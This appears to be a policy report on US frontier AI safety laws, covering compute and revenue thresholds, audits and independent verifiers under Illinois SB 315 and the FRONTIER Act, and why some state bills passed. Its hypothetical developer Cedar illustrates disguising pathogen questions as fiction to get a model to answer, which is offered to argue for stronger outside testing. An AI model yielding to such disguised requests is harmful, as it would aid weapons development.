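The number of companies that need frameworks should grow much more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can train many models and the revenue test excludes small firms. If the projections are right, the lighter duties will cover the most developers, since they apply at 10^26 operations regardless of revenue. By 2030, some of the 200 projected models could be ordinary commercial products, well behind the best models.

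Anthropic's lower compute threshold does not seem to cover many more companies. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an analysis of the draft bill by the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists five that meet the test: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. This count is probably low, since all five are American and the test has no nationality condition. A large Chinese developer could meet it through spending alone.

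Huxiu suspects the draft protects the leading companies, because a newcomer that crosses the threshold must pay for a safety team, outside evaluation and a reporting system all at once. But that newcomer would already be earning at least $500 million a year from AI or spending at least $1 billion a year on research, so these costs are unlikely to decide whether it survives.

### What a compute test misses

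The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that a fixed number could become obsolete. It was raised against California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, critics said the threshold might eventually catch routine models, and might miss smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

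The second problem could arise through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. A company might use 10^25 operations to train a model that inherits much of the ability of one trained with 2 × 10^26. In Illinois the small model would not be a frontier model. If the company had also trained the larger model, it would still be a frontier developer, but its framework would not have to cover the small one. If another company had trained the larger model, the company that made the small one might have no duties.

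The best answer to this objection is that compute is only a first filter. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) made this argument in comments on a draft of California's expert report. It recommended combining compute thresholds with exemptions, several tiers of duties and more than one definition, and considered tests of a model's capabilities a particularly promising addition.

A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, but can test the model's capabilities only once it exists. Compute is therefore a good trigger for precautions that have to start early, such as protecting model weights, but a poor way to decide that a model is safe. Anthropic's figure of 10^25 offers some protection against distillation and better training methods, because a developer could match a model at the American threshold with just over a tenth of the compute and still be covered.

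### Revenue and spending tests

A revenue test is easy to apply, since companies already calculate their revenue for accounts and taxes. It also spares small firms. Anthropic gave this as a reason to support SB 53, arguing that startups and smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

That is true of most startups, but a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is not a typical one. Investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells much, and Alder shows how such a laboratory can stay below $500 million in revenue. A developer that gives away its model weights could also have little revenue. Both of Anthropic's own federal proposals deal with this by accepting high spending in place of high revenue.

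The 2025 bills in New York and Michigan based coverage on spending rather than revenue. New York's original RAISE Act would have covered developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training, but the state then adopted California's revenue test. In Congress, the June draft's definition of a large developer was close to the states', according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the draft required even ordinary frontier developers to have more than $50 million in revenue. In July the sponsors removed the revenue requirement for the lowest tier and made spending the main test for the higher tiers.

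The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a good case for regulating the company rather than each model, with a trigger such as total annual spending on AI research or computing. A safety framework largely covers how a company behaves, including who can stop a release and how it stores its model weights, so a company-based test suits it well. Such a test can also cover a developer whose individual models are efficient, as long as the law doesn't also require a high compute total. The FRONTIER Act does require one, so it loses that advantage.

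It is hard to decide which spending counts. The FRONTIER Act includes money "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company accounts for it. Suppose a company buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses them both to train models and to answer customers' questions. If it attributes 60 percent of the cost to training, it stays below $1 billion, but at 70 percent it goes over. A regulator would need detailed records of how the company used the chips to dispute the split.

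Michigan's bill is more precise because it counts only computing and values it at the US market rental price. A developer that owns its chips therefore cannot reduce the figure by claiming they were cheap to run. But the test becomes weaker as prices fall. If rental prices halved, a developer could train with twice as much computing before reaching $100 million.

The FRONTIER Act has a larger gap, because a developer counts as large only if it has both high spending and some revenue. A laboratory could spend $20 billion, earn nothing, and avoid every duty that applies only to large developers. The revenue condition is presumably there to protect small organizations, but no small organization spends $1 billion on AI. The simplest solution is to drop the revenue condition for large developers. Replacing "and" with "or" would make the definition too broad, because it would include any frontier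 developer with $50 million in revenue.

The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3444, a failed bill that offered protection from lawsuits, covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. Because meeting either condition was enough, more developers would have qualified for the protection than if the bill had required both. The same test in a safety law would make the rules stricter by applying them to more developers.

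### Subsidiaries, unreleased models and foreign developers

A large company could try to avoid a revenue test by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. Illinois and Utah prevent this by including the revenue of all the developer's affiliates, meaning companies that "directly or indirectly" control it, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control would not count.

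The FRONTIER Act also includes affiliates, but the drafters seem to have shortened the definition too much. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires every kind of affiliate to be linked to the other company "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might well correct such an obvious error, but adding "directly or" would avoid the dispute. Michigan's bill has no rule on affiliates, so a group could divide its training among several subsidiaries that each stayed below $100 million.

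In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model above the threshold, even if it never releases the model. The Michigan Legislature's bill goes further by defining "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except use reasonably needed for development and testing, so a company that used an unreleased model to run its finances would have deployed it. The same bill lets a developer leave models that pose limited critical risk out of its protocol if it explains how it selects them, which is sensible because the $5 million test for a single model is so low.

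None of the US texts in the table exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act treats a release of weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new risk assessment, so the developer would have to publish a new transparency report. A company that modifies someone else's open model is a harder case. The Illinois definition arguably creates the same problem as South Korea's draft notice, because a company whose modest addition takes the model over the threshold could be responsible for the whole model.

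Foreign developers are not exempt. Crowell & Moring says the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which effectively means every major frontier developer in the world. The Illinois revenue test also counts sales outside the state. But a state could struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company that only offers weights for download, because the company may have no American office or bank account.

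Utah's bill would have exempted accredited colleges and universities when they developed or used frontier models only for academic research. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act's definitions have no such exemption. Its absence would rarely matter under the FRONTIER Act, because few universities could spend $1 billion on AI in three years. It could matter more in Illinois, because the revenue test includes all of an institution's income, and a private university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. The university would still have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations to be covered. Government laboratories seem to fall outside the Illinois act, since its definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

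### Who can change the thresholds

Fixed thresholds go out of date, so it matters who can change them. The July 2025 version of California's bill gave the attorney general considerable freedom to do so, including the power to adopt a test based on development cost, benchmark results or company size. The final law requires only regular recommendations on its definitions, and the legislature would have to act on them. Similarly, Illinois's emergency agency can recommend changes in its annual report but cannot make them. Nebraska's failed bill would have let the state's attorney general change the thresholds by regulation.

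Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary for AI security must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The under secretary can raise them by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but only Congress can lower them.

The one-way rule fits poorly with the bill's standard for these decisions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the thresholds should reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and the bill requires the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise a spending threshold or a compute threshold that has begun to cover routine models. But if better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the compute threshold should come down, and the under secretary could not lower it.

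The sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that no official could extend the rules to them. That concern is reasonable, and the compute threshold will quite likely need to rise, given the projected growth to more than 200 models. LawAI recommends regular reviews by a body with the necessary information and expertise, and the FRONTIER Act already provides for the reviews. Congress could let the under secretary lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, and keep the spending test to protect small companies.

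## Who would check that developers follow their frameworks

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will report on whether the company has kept its promises and obeyed the law, but not on whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, federally licensed verifiers would also judge the safeguards of the biggest companies. The most common objection to Illinois's act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act is that both let developers choose and pay their own auditors or verifiers.

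### Three things an outsider can check

1. Compliance with the framework. The outsider compares what the company promised with what it did.
2. Compliance with the law. The outsider checks legal duties, such as publishing transparency reports and not misleading the public.
3. Adequacy. The outsider judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, whatever the framework says.

In Illinois, checking whether a developer follows its framework overlaps with checking whether it obeys the law, because breaking a framework is illegal there. Whether the framework is adequate is a separate question and much harder to judge. Someone with experience in corporate compliance can find out whether a promised test took place, but only technical experts can say whether it was the right test.

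The table includes two bills that are not part of the main group. New York's A. 11636 would add outside checks to the RAISE Act, and Ohio's HB 628 would license verifiers for AI products in general.

| Text | Compliance with the framework | Compliance with the law | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Section 10 only | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Yes | False statements, publication and redactions | No, but the auditor must point out unclear passages |
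| New York A. 11636 | Yes | Redactions and public statements | No, but the verifier must point out unclear passages |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ohio HB 628 | No | No | Yes, against best-practice standards |

### The Illinois audit step by step

The text from the Illinois General Assembly sets out the process in some detail.

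1. The developer chooses an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies.
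3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The report must explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a short summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

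The audit and framework duties begin on the same day, January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that week would have little to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the duties begin.

The audit covers only Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the act's obligations in general, but the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor who discovered that a company had hidden an incident might still mention it, because the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents, but the act does not directly require the auditor to look for hidden incidents.

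The act doesn't define substantial compliance. A company that skips one of 50 minor tests has probably complied substantially, while one that skips its only test for biological weapons probably hasn't. The auditor has to decide the cases in between. An unfavorable report is not itself a violation, so the attorney general would have to sue over the failures the auditor found.

More surprisingly, the state has no clear right to see the full audit report. The agency and the attorney general can request only a version with the developer's redactions. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have them. The attorney general could probably obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but it would be most useful to read it before deciding whether to sue.

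### Michigan, New York and other states

The Michigan Legislature's HB 4668 would deal with vague frameworks better than the Illinois law. It would require auditors to report every passage that was "not stated clearly enough" to show whether the developer had complied. If a framework promised "appropriate" testing, for example, an Illinois auditor could accept almost any test, but a Michigan auditor would have to report that the promise was too vague to check. The developer would have 90 days to publish the report, and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted version.

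Michigan's bill does less to ensure that auditors are independent. The auditor must be "reputable" and employ or contract with experts in compliance and model safety, but the bill has no rule on conflicts of interest, so a developer could hire a firm that it partly owned.

Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but the amended law that takes effect in January does not. Secondary accounts disagree about this, but Latham & Watkins correctly finds that neither California nor New York has a counterpart to the Illinois audit. The text of A. 11636 confirms this for New York, because the bill would add a new section on outside verification and make violations of it subject to a fine.

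A. 11636 dates from July 29, 2026, three weeks after Illinois enacted SB 315. Under the bill (New York State Assembly, 2026), a verifier would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework, where the framework needed more clarity and detail, whether the redactions were lawful, and whether any of the developer's statements to the public or the government were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The verifier would write and publish its own summary, to prevent the developer from presenting the results too favorably. Officials could inspect the full report.

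Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier with no financial stake in them. From January 1, 2029, they could hire only firms accredited by the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a developer for some time after they leave the verifier. The bill is a good fix for the RAISE Act, but it has made little progress. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a bill-tracking page, shows Senator Andrew Gounardes's identical Senate version in committee.

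The failed Illinois bill HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have had auditors check whether a developer followed its own protocol. The independent model testing in the Massachusetts Senate's proposal comes much closer to checking whether a developer's framework is adequate.

Under Ohio's HB 628, the attorney general would license organizations to assess whether AI models and applications meet standards that reflect best practices for preventing injury and property damage. These organizations would judge products against outside standards, so a developer could not improve its result by promising less in its framework.

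### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

In the June draft, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have done all the checking. According to DLA Piper, they would have assessed legal compliance and adequacy twice a year for every large developer. In July the sponsors split this work into two parts.

The yearly compliance audit would apply to all large developers, starting a year after the bill becomes law. The U.S. House of Representatives text copies most of it from Illinois, including the rules on fees and financial interests, but the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. The federal auditor would have a right of access to the company's staff and systems as well as its documents, which is an improvement because an engineer may know that a test was careless even if the paperwork is perfect. The bill's rule on sending the government unredacted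 copies seems to cover audit reports too.

Only very large developers would need an IVO. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods for keeping up with the technology, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could license it only if every part of the plan was adequate. The developer would have to give the IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the IVO would have to disclose any material limits on that access.

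The assessment is continuous, with a report at least every six months. It covers models that the company uses only internally. After each report:

- the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations
- the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough
- by day 30, the developer must send the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report

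If an IVO learns that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, it must tell the developer and the under secretary within seven days. If it finds that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether someone else can reproduce the results.

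The Foundation for American Innovation likes this division because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The bill has no formula, but the natural reading is

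expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm it would cause

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $40 billion, and an IVO estimates a 1 percent chance that the model will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the safeguards are acceptable. If another IVO estimates a 5 percent chance, the expected harm is $50 billion and the same safeguards are unacceptable. Two careful experts could easily disagree by that much because there is so little experience to go on.

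A developer can also pass the test without removing risks that would be cheap to remove. If a $10 million filter would halve the chance of disaster in the first case, the developer would not need to add it, because the model has already passed. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in the Senate talks, would very probably require the filter. Because the test allows larger benefits to justify larger risks, the most useful models that pass could also be the most dangerous. The Seoul commitments instead had companies name a level of risk they would treat as intolerable.

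Some weighing is unavoidable, since a zero-risk standard would rule out any powerful model. But the under secretary has to set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to make IVOs consider cheap precautions. Putting that requirement in the bill would be safer.

### A perfect score on a weak framework

Cedar, a hypothetical, very large developer, promises in its framework that before each release, staff will ask the model 200 direct questions about making pathogens, and that the release will go ahead only if the model refuses at least 180. The newest model refuses 190. Cedar keeps complete records, the right executive approves the release, and the company publishes the result.

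Cedar would easily pass a compliance audit. It would also pass in Illinois if its framework covered the ten required topics and its other documents were in order. The auditor might think the test was poor, but the report has to describe deviations from the framework and the law, and Cedar has none.

An IVO could go beyond Cedar's questions. Suppose its experts rewrite the 200 questions as scenes from a novel, and the model answers 120 of them in enough detail to help an amateur. The IVO could then find that the risk outweighs the benefits, and recommend a stronger filter and tests with disguised requests.

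Cedar would have to respond to the recommendations, but it would not clearly have to follow them. The bill fines a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, skipping a report or misrepresenting the facts, but not for having inadequate safeguards or rejecting a recommendation. The under secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this seems to refer to corrective action by the IVO. Cedar could therefore write that it planned no changes, publish the redacted report and keep selling the model.

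Under the bill, the under secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks might still rule out such a narrow test, and the secretary of commerce could stop Cedar with an emergency order if the danger was imminent. Bad publicity might also change the company's mind. But a risk can be unacceptable without being imminent, and it would be odd to license verifiers and then let developers ignore them. Requiring developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations, with a right of appeal to the under secretary, would solve the problem.

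### Auditors that developers choose and pay

An Illinois developer selects its auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The ban on linking the fee to the result prevents the most direct pressure, but an auditor can still expect to lose next year's contract if it writes a harsh report. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that this control over future work gives a developer significant leverage over the findings, even if the law bans conflicts of interest.

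Frontier AI developers have unusually strong leverage over their auditors because there are so few developers to audit. If only six companies need an audit, a specialist firm that offends one of them loses a sixth of its possible market. The Illinois rule on financial interests may not cover consulting. A firm that earns far more from advising a developer than from auditing it has a strong reason to be lenient, but it could argue that a consulting contract is not a financial interest "in" the developer.

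The LessWrong essay calls accreditation the standard solution and suggests that New York's new office develop the criteria with technical bodies such as NIST. A. 11636 would do roughly that. Accreditation should keep out incompetent firms and those with obvious conflicts of interest. It does much less to reduce firms' incentive to please their clients, because accredited firms would still compete for the same few developers.

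Fathom, an organization that promotes the IVO model, says the FRONTIER Act deals with bad IVOs by licensing several competing ones and letting the government revoke an IVO's license when its work fails in practice. This argument has some merit, because an IVO would lose its license if an AI model it had verified turned out to have unacceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A cautious IVO would therefore have a reason to record the problems it found.

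But this incentive is weaker for catastrophic risks, because catastrophes are too rare to expose mistakes often. A lenient IVO could satisfy clients for years before a disaster exposed its work. The bill would then protect it from lawsuits over the disaster, except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would assess a frontier model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. Still, this is close to complete immunity, and it makes the under secretary's supervision almost the only check on an IVO.

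Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would address the incentive more directly. Anthropic suggested random assignment among highly rated evaluators in June, but left it out of its October draft bill. Representative Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act includes changes on evaluators' access and on how the government assigns them. Trahan released a section-by-section summary on November 19, carried by Targeted News Service, and promised the full bill text later. The bill will need to specify who pays the evaluator and whether a developer can reject the one it is assigned. If developers can veto the government's choice, they will regain much of their leverage over evaluators.

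Government assignment also has a drawback, because an administration could send a hostile evaluator to a company it disliked or a friendly one to a company it favored. Random selection from a list of qualified firms would reduce that risk and is probably the best of these options, provided the list is long enough.

### Who is qualified to do the work

A long list of auditors may be the hardest thing to get. A column in The Korea Times (2026) credits Illinois for requiring the audit but points out that the state has no license, certification or registry for these auditors, and no board to admit or discipline them. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where standards have developed over decades. No comparable rules exist for deciding how many safety tests to sample, or how serious a deviation must be before it is material.

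The shortage should be less serious for compliance audits than for assessments of adequacy. An accounting or law firm could check Cedar's records with the help of a few technical experts. Rewriting the pathogen questions and judging the answers requires people who understand both biology and AI models, and developers want to hire them too. New York's proposed limit on verifiers' employees moving to developers would protect verifiers' independence but could make it harder for them to recruit.

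Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) starting one year after the under secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. The duty would never begin if no suitable organization applied. Licensing one small IVO would set the deadline for every very large developer, even if that IVO could serve only one of them. IVOs could subcontract specialized work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. The yearly compliance audits would start on schedule even if there were too few auditors.

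Supporters of IVOs accept that the methods are unfinished and treat this as a reason to keep those methods out of the statute. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article by a Fathom staff member, says the existing state laws leave developers "grading their own homework" and compares independent verification to a crash test. The comparison is a little generous. Crash tests help car buyers partly because every car hits the same barrier at the same speed, whereas each IVO would propose its own tests. Two developers with different IVOs could get results that nobody could compare, unless the under secretary required common tests.

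Auditors also need records that developers make at the time of testing. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. Michigan's bill has the strongest record-keeping rule, since it would require developers to keep their tests and results for five years in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted documents and audit reports, but not the underlying test data. If Cedar had deleted its model's answers and kept only the score of 190, an Illinois auditor could not check whether staff had counted the refusals correctly.

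AVERI wants Congress to clarify some of the FRONTIER Act's auditing provisions, though its policy director, Nat Purser, called them strong, according to statements from Lori Trahan's office. Illinois could clarify its own rules without waiting for Congress, but its emergency agency's first recommendations are not due until a year after the audit duty begins.

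## Why some proposals passed and others did not

US state legislators introduced 12 safety framework bills in 2025 and 2026, and three became law, in California, New York and Illinois. In all three states, Democrats ran the government, Anthropic supported the bill, and the final text was close to California's and contained no child protection plan. Any of these could help explain the result, but three cases are too few to show which mattered. The White House also tried to discourage state AI laws, and political pressure seems to have done more than lawsuits to stop framework bills.

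### Twelve bills in nine states

The count includes any bill that would require developers of the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk. House and Senate versions of a bill count as one proposal, along with any amendments and any larger package that absorbed it.

The starting list is IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), which on March 3 marked 15 entries as covering frontier or foundation models. Four of them do not meet the rule:

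- Connecticut's SB 5 became law, but Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, finds that legislators took only whistleblower protection from the California and New York model.
- Virginia's HB 713 imposes just one kind of duty, according to the tracker.
- New York's A 768 is about discrimination by automated systems.
- Vermont's H.341 mixes several subjects, and leaving it out is a judgment call.

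Two similar Illinois bills, HB 4799 and SB 3312, count as one. Illinois's SB 315, which was still a placeholder in March, and Minnesota's HF 4532 bring the total to 12.

| Status in early December 2026 | Bills | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 12 | Four in Illinois, one each in California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nebraska, New York, Tennessee and Utah |
| Passed at least one chamber | 5 | California, Illinois (SB 315), Massachusetts, New York, Tennessee |
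| Enacted | 3 | California, Illinois (SB 315), New York |
| Dead | 7 | Three in Illinois, one each in Minnesota, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah |
| Pending | 2 | Massachusetts, Michigan |

Five of the framework texts appeared in 2025 and seven in 2026. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the three other Illinois bills as failed and the Massachusetts package as passed by both chambers. But Mendelsohn (2026) points out in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version had no frontier AI rules.

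Framework bills are rare. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) put 2.9 percent of the 210 AI bills it tracked in 2025, or about six, in the frontier category. A quarter of framework bills became law, compared with about 7 percent of state AI bills overall. The overall rate combines Brennen's count of 109 state AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026, with the figure of more than 1,500 bills in Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one more framework law would raise the framework rate by eight percentage points.

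### Five explanations

| Explanation | Case that fits best | Case that fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to California's text | New York, which rewrote its act to match | Massachusetts, where a near copy stalled and a stricter version passed the Senate |
| Support from large developers | Illinois SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both approved | Illinois SB 3261, which Anthropic supported and which failed |
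| Party control | Illinois, where Democrats hold both chambers and the governorship | Massachusetts, where Democrats do too but have not passed a bill in over a year |
| Opposition from the White House | Utah | Tennessee, where the White House gave feedback on the bill and it still died |
| Added subjects | Nebraska, where a chatbot bill replaced the whole text | Massachusetts, where the framework duty advanced only inside a larger package |

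CSIS attributes passage to similarity with California's law, finding that the most demanding proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. None of the newer state bills it compared includes the duty to build in a full shutdown, which helped make California's SB 1047 controversial. California legislators also added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, and New York dropped its own. But New York's legislature had passed the stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the cuts came in a deal with the governor. Similarity to California's law may therefore matter more for getting a governor's signature than for getting a bill through the legislature. Illinois then passed an audit requirement that California had rejected.

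Support from one large developer has not been enough to pass a bill. OpenAI backed SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill, which is outside this report's count, but both that bill and the one Anthropic preferred failed. Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* puts Google and OpenAI on the other side, but the Senate still passed the proposal. PYMNTS reports that technology companies and allied political committees have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to influence AI policy, but that spending is hard to connect to the fate of a particular state bill.

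Party control matches all three enactments, but it predicts little about AI laws in general. According to Brennen, 69 percent of states under full Democratic control and 61 percent of those under full Republican control had enacted at least one AI law in 2026 by July 1. Both the Illinois and Tennessee Houses passed their framework bills unanimously. If party control affects which framework bills pass, it probably does so through the leaders who decide which bills get a final vote.

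White House opposition best explains why Utah's proposal failed, but it did not stop Illinois from passing one. The Illinois sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, answered President Trump's threat against state AI laws by saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" (Associated Press, carried by Fortune, 2026). Tennessee is hard to explain even if the pressure works only on Republicans, because Republicans there seem to have accommodated the White House and still did not pass the bill.

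All four bills with child protection plans died. Three of them were in legislatures with Republican majorities, and the fourth, SB 3261, was competing with other framework bills in Illinois. Nobody can use these cases to separate the effect of adding child protection from the effect of party control.

Three laws are too few to show why some proposals passed and others did not. The three share nearly every feature that might explain their success, and they were not independent, since New York copied California and Illinois copied both. CSIS adds that state lawmakers coordinated and that many of the same companies and campaign groups worked on several of the bills.

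The most informative comparison is within Illinois, because the party in power, the governor and the White House were the same for all four bills. SB 315 differed from the other three mainly in that its sponsors had satisfied more of the interested parties, including both big AI companies, Senate Republicans and the agency that would run it. This suggests that a negotiated text matters more than any one sponsor or supporter. But legislative leaders normally choose one bill on a subject, so the other three would probably have failed whatever they contained.

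### The December order and its lawsuits

Trump signed the order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after attempts to preempt them through Congress's budget and defense bills had failed. Under the order, a Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" ones and looks for ways to withhold federal broadband money from the states that have them.

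The Justice Department announced its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the attorney general or an appointee leads the task force, which includes members from the civil division and the solicitor general's office and consults David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Creating the task force does not itself displace any state law. Baker Botts explains that the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it to the task force, and that the administration is relying on executive power rather than a preemption statute. Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for publishing the list of state laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

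Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination was the only state law the order named. The AI company xAI sued over the law on April 9, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Engine recounts that a court paused enforcement and that the governor signed a much lighter replacement on May 14. The federal government got most of what it wanted without winning a final judgment.

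However, the Colorado case is a poor model for challenging a framework law. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework includes no such requirement.

A challenger would more likely argue that one state is regulating the whole country. An essay in Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, argues that farmers can build separate pens to meet California's animal welfare rules for pork, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023, but a laboratory cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. This argument is weak against SB 53, which requires documents and leaves the training to the developer, though it would be a good one against a law that dictated how to train a model. A company could also object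 that the state is compelling it to speak. That argument has not succeeded so far against California's separate law on training data. According to Engine, a federal court declined to block that law when a major developer challenged it.

The funding threat may have deterred more legislation than the lawsuits did. MultiState says it led lawmakers in Virginia, which Democrats control, to hold back on AI legislation, so the pressure was not limited to Republicans. But Brennen tested this across the country and found no clear pattern. States with a new AI law had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, and those without had $921 million. This seems to support the idea that the threat deterred legislation, but the evidence is weak because it depends on one state. If California, which was expected to pass an AI law later in the year, moved to the first group, the averages would be $874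 million for states with a new law and $780 million for those without.

The order probably influenced what states chose to regulate. It exempted child safety, which gave Republican legislators who wanted to act on AI a safer subject than frontier models, and Nebraska's took it up. In the first half of 2026, 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight of them under full Republican control. Overall, 29 states had enacted an AI law of some kind by July 1, compared with 39 a year earlier.

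### Early access as a rival to legislation

The administration's view of frontier models changed in the spring. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said officials were considering an order allowing the release of such models only after "they've been proven safe".

The order that Trump signed in June was much milder. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to models before release (up to 30 days before, according to Lawfare) and disclaimed any licensing requirement. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

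Early access competes with framework laws because it lets a federal tester try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, while a California official mostly reads what the developer wrote about its own tests. A legislator worried about a particular danger could reasonably prefer the tester. Opponents of legislation can also cite early access to argue that new laws are unnecessary. Trump used a version of this argument in September when he said existing authorities were adequate.

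But access agreements replace only a small part of a framework law. A company can stop cooperating, the public may learn nothing about the results, and testing before release misses models that the company uses only internally. An access agreement also doesn't require the developer to keep its safety promises or report a stolen model. In Illinois, voluntary testing would not count as an equivalent federal standard because it includes no audit. However, if other legislatures adopted the clause in SB 3444 that accepted federal testing instead of a published protocol, access agreements would directly replace frameworks.

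The arrangement also looked less voluntary within days, after the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Brennen contrasts this with the administration's steady opposition to state rules on the same models. The executive branch may therefore have weakened the case for state laws and strengthened the case for a federal one.

### What a fourth state law would add

Law firms, companies and critics of regulation largely agree that a few big states can set the rules for the whole country. While the main framework bills were still pending, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that state legislators hoped their laws might become national standards in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks this happened once Illinois joined California and New York. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive AI law in California would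 probably have that effect, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared the effect to fumes escaping from a laboratory hood.

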